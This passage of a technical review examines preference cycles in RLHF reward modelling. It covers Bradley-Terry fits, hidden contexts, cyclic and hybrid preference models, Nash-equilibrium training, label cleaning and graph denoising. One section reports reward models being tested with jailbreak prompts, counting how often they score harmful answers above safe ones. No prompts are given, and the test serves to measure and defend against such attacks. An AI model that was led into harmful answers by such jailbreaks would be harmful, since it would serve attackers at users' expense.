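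Cycles become hard to avoid as the number of responses grows. If three raters rank responses at random, any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. When the responses are divided into separate groups of three, each group's chance is independent of the others, so the chance that no group forms a cycle is 0.56 for 30 responses and 0.003 for 300. The true chance of avoiding cycles is lower, because responses from different groups can also form cycles.

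These cycles come from the small number of raters. In the Luce model, the probability that a rater puts i above j is

weight of i / (weight of i + weight of j),

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The population that the raters come from therefore has no cycles, and one score per response fits its preferences perfectly. With three responses whose weights are 9, 3 and 1, the majorities of three raters form a cycle only 0.8% of the time, and the chance goes to zero as more raters vote. Random rankings have no cycles in the population either, since every pair is tied. Larger panels still produce majority cycles in that case, but the majorities get closer and closer to one half. A cycle of 51% majorities costs a reward model only 0.0002 nats per comparison.

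If only the three raters' preferences matter, their cycles are real. But developers usually treat raters as a sample of a chatbot's users. In that case, the theorem describes sampling error that more votes would remove.

Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within countries, whereas the Luce model assumes that two people's rankings differ only by chance. These differences could produce lasting cycles or none, depending on how the rankings combine. The small panels of designers studied by Zhu and colleagues produced fewer cycles than random rankings would. This is consistent with the Luce model, which also predicts fewer cycles when responses differ in quality.

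The number of responses also limits where the theorem applies. A chatbot can produce unlimited answers to a prompt, so the theorem may apply to everything it could write, but preference datasets usually contain only two to nine responses per prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few. They also leave open how large an error the cycles cause, which matters more to a developer than whether a cycle exists.

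### Conflict without excess loss

The excess loss can be zero even when raters are deeply divided, because it compares the model with the pooled share. Suppose half of the raters choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other half choose B over A 90% of the time. The pooled share is 1/2, the margin is zero, and equal scores predict the share perfectly. Giving each group its own scores would reduce the average loss from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. Using one score per response therefore adds 0.368 nats per comparison, more than six times the excess loss from the 2/3 cycle.

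Log loss divides into disagreement and cycles just as squared error does. If the 2/3 cycle comes from three people with fixed rankings, disagreement accounts for 0.637 nats of the loss on each comparison and the cycle for 0.057.

More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the two groups. With three responses, every pair splits evenly whether two equal groups hold opposite rankings, all six rankings are equally common, or everyone is indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotators and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. If there are two opposed groups, only two of the six possible orders would appear in such rankings. Several pairwise answers from the same person would also work if the dataset recorded who gave them.

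An even split can also mean that raters missed an important difference. Xing models a rater's log-odds of choosing one response over another as

default + attention × true difference in value.

The default covers influences such as presentation order and format. The true difference is the one the rater would see after careful thought. With no default, a log-odds of zero can mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way raters did not notice. For example, a fluent answer may contain a subtle error that takes time to check.

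More votes help only if raters pay some attention to the difference between the responses. In Xing's model, when attention is low, the number of votes needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number. The votes alone can't measure attention, because any set of true values can produce any observed log-odds if the defaults are chosen to match. A developer would need other evidence, such as response times or a second judgment from raters with more time and better tools.

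### Residuals without opposed values

The opposite error is to treat a residual as evidence that people want different things. For example, two equally large groups might each follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The first group scores A four points above B and is indifferent between B and C. The second is indifferent between A and B and scores B four points above C.

| Pair | Gap, group 1 | Gap, group 2 | Pooled share | Pooled log-odds |
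|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 0 | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| B over C | 0 | 4 | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| A over C | 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 4.00 |

The groups never oppose each other, and both would be satisfied with A. Yet the first two log-odds add up to 2.10 and the third is 4.00, so no scores can match all three. The cyclicity ratio is 6.6%. The best scalar fit predicts shares of 79%, 79% and 93%, at an excess loss of 0.013 nats per comparison, almost a quarter of the price of the 2/3 cycle. (This fit is more lopsided than the actual votes on the first two pairs, so the condition in the lower-bound theorem excludes it.)

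The residual arises because pooling averages probabilities, and log-odds are not proportional to probabilities. Averaging the two groups' score gaps would give 2, 2 and 4, which are consistent. But averaging a 98% preference with an even split gives 74%, whose log-odds are 1.05 rather than 2.

*MiCRo* (2025) describes pooled preferences as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one per subgroup, with proportions that depend on the prompt. It cites earlier work showing that a single reward function systematically underfits such data. The example is consistent with that finding, but it also shows that a single reward can underfit even when the subgroups don't need different answers. A mixture would predict the votes better, but A would still be the recommended answer for everyone.

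Differences in attention can produce a residual even if all raters have identical values. In one of Xing's examples, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, while A's advantages over both are hard to see. At one setting, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over either B or C, and 2.0 for B over C. About 60% of raters then choose A in each of its comparisons, and 88% choose B over C.

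All three majorities are correct, and there is no Condorcet cycle. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. A chatbot tuned on these scores would learn to give the second-best answer. Here the residual points to a problem with the ranking, even though it comes from how raters looked at the responses.

### Hidden contexts and the Borda count

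The wrong order in Xing's example follows from a general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks items by their average win rate, which is a form of the Borda count. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 64% because it beats C easily, so B ranks above A. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each item its own score. Reward-model datasets satisfy neither condition exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

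The theorem applies to any hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, and random errors of judgment.

A hidden context can distort the scores without leaving any residual. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers lose one unit of value from seeing this information and 20% gain twenty. Showing it adds 3.2 units of value on average, but 80% of the choices go against it. The reward model fits these choices perfectly by scoring the information 1.39 points below the alternative, and the chatbot learns to leave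 it out.

Votes record which option each person prefers but not how strongly. In the Borda count, each person in effect scores an item by its percentile rank among the alternatives, which limits the influence of very strong preferences. This limit hurts the low-income students, but it also prevents a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result, so whether it is a fault depends on the case.

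Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the Borda order matches the order of average value if the hidden variation is independent across items and has the same distribution for each, apart from some unusual distributions. Without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to answer dishonestly, because they can help a favorite by voting against its closest rival in every comparison.

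To detect hidden contexts, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that give each response a distribution of scores. One version estimates a mean and a variance, while the categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. Responses that do well in some contexts and badly in others should get a wide distribution.

They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. The data given to the models did not indicate which instruction applied. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often the models' scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

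| Training data | Model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

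The cautious versions judge a response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, which penalizes answers that are helpful but harmful. Compared with the single-score model, the cautious categorical version nearly halved the jailbreak rate, but its agreement on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. Modeling the distribution without focusing on its low end gave no protection against jailbreaks.

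The distributions also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the mean-and-variance version, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. In the categorical version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The two versions give very different values for the same data, so the numbers are comparable only within one version.

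A graph decomposition of individual responses could not have found this conflict, because HH-RLHF has only two replies per conversation, so the graph has almost no loops. The distributional models can detect it because they compare similar responses across conversations, and the same kind of answer wins under one instruction and loses under the other.

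## Modelling cycles or cleaning them out of training data

When one score per response can't fit the preference data exactly, a developer can train a model that represents cycles or change the data until such scores fit. Modelling the cycles makes sense if raters would give the same answers again, and changing the data makes sense if they made mistakes. Ordinary reward-model training does neither, so cycles add to its loss.

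### Vectors in place of scores

The General Preference Model, which dates from 2024, gives each response a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, extend to longer vectors, each response has two coordinates, a and b. The log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

s(i,j) = a(i) · b(j) − b(i) · a(j).

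Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as it must for a margin. In matrix notation, the formula is v(i)ᵀ W v(j), where v(i) is the vector for i and W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so reflecting W across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry. For longer vectors, the model groups the coordinates into pairs and adds up the results from each pair.

The formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, therefore form a perfect cycle. If their length is about 0.89, each response beats the next with log-odds of log 2, which reproduces the two-thirds Condorcet cycle. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a(i) − a(j), so an ordinary reward is a special case. With enough coordinates, the vectors can reproduce any table of log-odds.

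Some earlier models could also represent cycles, because they took both responses as input together and predicted the winner. Comparing every pair among ten responses this way takes 45 runs of the network, and the prediction can change with the order of the two responses. The General Preference Model processes each response once, so ten responses take ten runs, and their order doesn't affect the prediction.

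### Adding a cyclic term to a reward

With only two coordinates, the model can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. All the responses it beats have to lie within half a turn of it, while the members of a cycle are spread all the way round. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this with the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary reward r:

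s(i,j) = r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j).

The vectors have length 1, which limits the cyclic term, so a high enough reward puts a response above the whole cycle.

Huang and colleagues also state that, for any fixed number of coordinates, there are some cycles for which the General Preference Model cannot represent a response that beats every response in the cycle. Their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and those vectors use every coordinate. Longer vectors can produce the same margins in only two coordinates, and a second pair of coordinates can then represent the dominant response. Apart from how it scales the vectors, the hybrid model is itself a General Preference Model with two extra coordinates, one for the reward and one constant. Its advantage over a larger General Preference Model is therefore more likely to come from easier training than from what it can represent.

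The theory behind the hybrid model divides preferences the same way HodgeRank does on a complete graph with equal weights. It defines a response's score as its average margin against all responses, and the cyclic part as what remains of the margins after subtracting the score differences. HodgeRank scores on such a graph are also average margins, such as A's 0.133 in the earlier hand-worked triangle with margins of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The hybrid model uses log-odds as the margins. The two methods can differ when the weights are unequal.

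The trained model matches this division only approximately. Its cyclic term contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero, and limiting their length to 1 doesn't ensure that. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. Some of the ranking had therefore ended up in the cyclic term, so the size of that term is not a cyclicity ratio. An analyst could correct this after training, without changing any prediction, by subtracting m, the average vector for a prompt's responses, from every v(i) and adding v(i)ᵀ W m to every r(i). This moves the misplaced ranking back into the reward.

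### Cycles built for testing

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model could learn cycles by building some from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that an AI model had rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that each beat another on a different criterion. For example, A might be more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more truthful than A. They then recorded preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A.

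On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, the General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. A model that gives each response a single score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so its accuracy cannot exceed 66.7%. The Bradley-Terry model came within about five points of that limit on three of the four datasets, though Zhang and colleagues compare its results to random guessing.

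Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beat the other three. Accuracy first rose to about 75%, the score a model would get by learning the fourth response's three wins and guessing on the other three pairs. It rose further as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner and ended up more accurate than a General Preference Model with four coordinates. One with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

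These experiments test what the models can represent. They don't show that raters produce cycles, because the researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, and each criterion on its own gives a consistent ranking. Zhang and colleagues also present examples from UltraFeedback that they say are cyclic without a change of criterion, but a few chosen examples can't show how common such cycles are.

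### Results on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 tests reward models, mostly on picking the best of four responses. One of its six categories, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers and tests whether the model separates them from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues trained all the models on the same roughly 80,000 comparisons, starting from two open language models. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with the number of vector coordinates in brackets.

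| Model | Gemma-2B-it: average | Gemma-2B-it: Ties | Llama-3.1-8B: average | Llama-3.1-8B: Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 37.25 | 70.10 | 73.53 |
| General Preference Model (2) | 55.32 | 38.24 | 70.08 | 71.57 |
| General Preference Model (4) | 56.40 | 37.25 | 69.69 | 73.53 |
| Hybrid (2, plus a reward) | 57.63 | 39.22 | 70.95 | 74.51 |
| Hybrid (4, plus a reward) | 57.12 | 39.22 | 70.67 | 74.51 |

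With Gemma-2B-it, the better hybrid model scored 1.23 points above the best General Preference Model and 1.70 above Bradley-Terry. With the larger Llama model, it scored 0.85 above Bradley-Terry. Small design changes had effects of similar size. For example, removing the limit on vector length raised the larger Llama hybrid's average by 0.58 points.

Huang and colleagues single out Ties as evidence that the hybrid model handles complex preferences, but its lead over Bradley-Terry in that category seems to be two questions with Gemma and one with Llama. Every Ties score in the table is a multiple of 1/102, which suggests that the category has 102 questions. A high score on RewardBench 2 is also not evidence of cycles, because a single score for each answer is enough to rank right answers above wrong ones.

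The evidence for the General Preference Model has also weakened. Using Gemma-2B-it, Zhang and colleagues reported a 7.44-point lead over Bradley-Terry on the original RewardBench. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the lead was about 1.2 points. It shrank mainly because their Bradley-Terry model scored 79.76, compared with 74.85 in the earlier paper. The General Preference Models with two and four coordinates scored about the same in both papers.

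### A target when no response beats all others

A reward model gives the chatbot the simple target of producing the response with the highest score. A Condorcet cycle has no such response, because whichever one the chatbot gives, most raters prefer another in the cycle.

Some researchers therefore train the chatbot towards a Nash equilibrium. They treat training as a game between two policies, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which a chatbot gives each possible response. Each policy answers the prompt, and the one whose response raters prefer wins. The target is the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

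max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Both players have the same options, so there is always a policy that wins at least half the time against any other, if identical responses count as half a win. Social choice theorists call such a policy a von Neumann winner. Huang and colleagues credit *Nash learning from human feedback* (2024) with introducing this approach to language models.

In the two-thirds Condorcet cycle, the equilibrium assigns each response a probability of 1/3. In the hand-worked triangle, it assigns 1/3 to A, 1/6 to B and 1/2 to C. HodgeRank ranked A first, with B and C tied for last, but C gets the highest probability in the equilibrium because it is the only response that beats A.

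The two targets can also differ when there is no cycle. In the earlier example of three voters who rank A, B, C and two who rank B, C, A, the equilibrium always gives A, which beats both others, while the Borda count puts B first. Adding or removing a losing response such as C doesn't change the equilibrium, which is a good argument for using it.

However, an equilibrium doesn't divide responses among groups of users. If 51% of people prefer A to everything else, the chatbot always gives A and the other 49% never get their choice. If the cycle came from rating errors, randomising also makes the chatbot give worse responses part of the time.

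Self-play training approaches the equilibrium in rounds. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by exp(η · its win rate against the current policy), where η is the step size. In theory, the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. This guarantee doesn't cover the latest policy, which may keep cycling. When A is common, C gains because it beats A, then B gains because it beats C, and then A gains again because it beats B.

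### Win rates after training

Huang and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with three rounds of self-play, using different preference models as the judge. GPT models compared the tuned chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4 models on two sets of prompts. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate is corrected for answer length. The columns show which language model the judge came from.

| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Llama |
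|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 33.13% | 33.13% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08% | 40.56% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model | 40.25% | 41.14% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.00% | 40.62% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid with changing weights | 44.75% | 41.90% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The hybrid model helped most when the judge was small. With the Llama judge and the same training method, the hybrid model's win rate on AlpacaEval was almost identical to Bradley-Terry's. One person who checked 500 of the AI verdicts agreed with 88% of them.

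The last row comes from a schedule that multiplies the ranking term by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t in round t. The cyclic term has no weight in the first round, and in the third round it has about a quarter of the ranking term's weight. The best results thus came from giving the cyclic term less weight. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule and started with the cyclic term alone, the win rate on AlpacaEval with the Llama judge fell from 41.90% to 38.66%.

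The gains over Bradley-Terry may therefore come from a better reward rather than from modelling cycles. One could test this directly by training the hybrid model and then removing its cyclic term before using it as a judge, but the published ablations don't include that comparison.

Answer length also complicates the earlier results. When Zhang and colleagues used the small judge and the same self-play method, the uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.6% with the General Preference Model and 42.1% with Bradley-Terry. But the answers with the General Preference Model were 17% longer, and after correction for length its win rate was 36.1%, compared with 40.0% for Bradley-Terry.

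### Correcting the labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and improves the training data. It collects 40 million preference pairs and looks for those where a trained reward model's prediction differs from the recorded choice. This can expose cycles without searching for them, because a scalar model must get at least one comparison in every cycle wrong, but it finds ordinary labelling errors in the same way.

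The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, people carefully checked a set of pairs, and the developers tested the current reward model on them. The developers then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the model had got wrong or predicted with low confidence. For each checked pair where the model gave the correct choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. For the others, they retrieved 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.7 led to three. Language models relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

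The second stage needed no further human work. A pair stayed unchanged if the reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.5, and language models judged the rest. A second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had checked, provided another filter. This left 26 million pairs. The developers tried reversing the labels on discarded pairs but didn't give doubtful pairs a lower weight.

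Their ablations show that human checking mattered most. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. In a single-round test, relabelling by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without those examples.

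How people checked the pairs also made a large difference. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had notes on what a good answer needed, it reached 72.1. When they also had to look up facts and have code run, it reached 74.2. This suggests that many of the bad labels were about things with a right answer.

Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed also helped. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and 88.6 with the reversed pairs added. By the benchmarks' standards, many of the original labels were wrong. But most benchmarks accept only one answer for each pair, so a higher score doesn't show whether reversing the labels corrected mistakes or overruled a minority.

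Relabelling can erase a minority preference, just as deleting outliers can. If 80 records prefer A to B and 20 prefer B to A, the second stage would keep the 80 and send the 20 to language models, which might reverse them all. Training on the now unanimous data would then keep pushing the scores of A and B apart.

### Removing edges until no cycle remains

Graph denoising removes cycles from preference data. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine the judgments of several AI judges into one graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. They then use a fast approximation to find the lowest-weight set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, as in a Kemeny ranking, and remove those arrows. Finally, they rank the responses by how many others each can reach along the remaining arrows.

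When GPT-4o compared ten responses to each question, 64% of the preference graphs for programming questions and 38% of those for mathematics questions contained a cycle. Ten responses form 120 triples, though, so a low rate of cyclic triples could produce these figures.

To test the method, Hu and colleagues had three small language models choose the best of ten responses on five benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 53.7% with a simple vote, 54.9% with the combined graph and 56.1% after denoising. A single larger judge, Qwen2-72B, improved from 53.1% to 55.0%, mostly on programming questions. Several of these benchmarks have checkable answers, so removing contradictions should help there.

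Their theorem assumes that there is one true order and that each judge's graph is a noisy copy of it, with every arrow reversed independently with probability below one half. The chance of failing to recover the order then falls exponentially as judges are added. For ten responses and a 30% error rate, the theorem requires about 375 judges to guarantee recovery with 95% probability, so it is little help in interpreting the experiments with three judges. If the judges disagree because they have different standards, there is no single order to recover.

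Denoising can remove a real majority preference, as the Condorcet cycle shows. The three majorities are equally strong, so the choice of which arrow to remove is arbitrary. If the arrow from C to A is removed, the remaining order is A, B, C, which is the first rater's ranking. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the votes for the other two pairs scores A log 2 above B and B log 2 above C. It therefore predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds of the raters chose C.

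The excess loss on the original votes is 0.170 nats per comparison, three times the 0.057 that equal scores would give. The same model fits the cleaned data perfectly, so a developer who measured the fit only after cleaning would conclude that the model had improved.

### Several orders in one model

A residual can also come from a mixture of consistent orders. Chawla and colleagues explain the language models' cycles described earlier this way, and in September 2026 they tested the explanation on the same choices. Their evidence concerns the preferences of the models, not of the people who rate the models.

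They assume that a model draws one of several orders each time it answers. If it uses order k with probability π(k), the chance that it chooses i over j is

Σₖ π(k) · [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) · σ(sₖ(i) − sₖ(j))],

where sₖ contains the scores for order k and α(k) is the share of answers that are random guesses. To check whether the extra orders only fitted noise, Chawla and colleagues hid every answer about a fifth of the pairs and predicted those answers from the rest. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single order. It helped most on the runaway-car dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes.

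The number of orders varied widely across models and tasks. On the dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B used one order and DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.9. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B used about three. For city populations, the extra orders reflected factual errors. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orders and 41st in its main one.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the dilemmas. One order, with 59% of the weight, prioritised children and pregnant women, and a second, with 26%, prioritised doctors and executives. These orders may belong to different people.

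In simulations, the method recovered up to four orders well but did worse with five, which is close to the highest numbers it found. Errors that affect several items together could also look like an extra order.

### An experiment to choose between them

Cleaning has the best evidence of practical benefit, and is clearly right when a label contradicts a fact. Fitting a cyclic term keeps preferences that cleaning might delete, but it can fit noise when data is sparse. A mixture is the most useful of the three when different groups want different responses, because it can give each group its own scores. A cyclic term and a mixture can both reproduce the same pooled cycle, so we can't always tell from pooled votes alone which model is right.

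A suitable experiment would need the same people to answer twice. It could use 200 prompts with five responses each, which gives ten pairs and six independent cycles per prompt. Thirty people would judge every pair using one written criterion, then do so again a week later with the two responses in each pair swapping sides, for a total of 120,000 judgments. The table shows how the second set of answers would distinguish between the explanations.

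| Result in the second session | Likely source of the cycles | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The cycles mostly disappear | Errors | Clean the data |
| People repeat their own consistent rankings, and the majority cycles return | Different orders | Fit a mixture |
| People repeat their own cycles | Cyclic preferences | Fit a cyclic term |

Some of the prompts should have checkable answers, with the correct answer as the standard, because people can repeat a mistake.

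For the others, a developer could train four models on the first session's votes from twenty of the people: Bradley-Terry on the original votes, Bradley-Terry on cleaned votes, the hybrid model and a mixture. The developer would then compare how well each predicts the votes of the remaining ten people. These test votes have to stay uncleaned, because cleaning them with the same procedure would remove answers that the Bradley-Terry model trained on cleaned votes gets wrong, giving it an unfair advantage.
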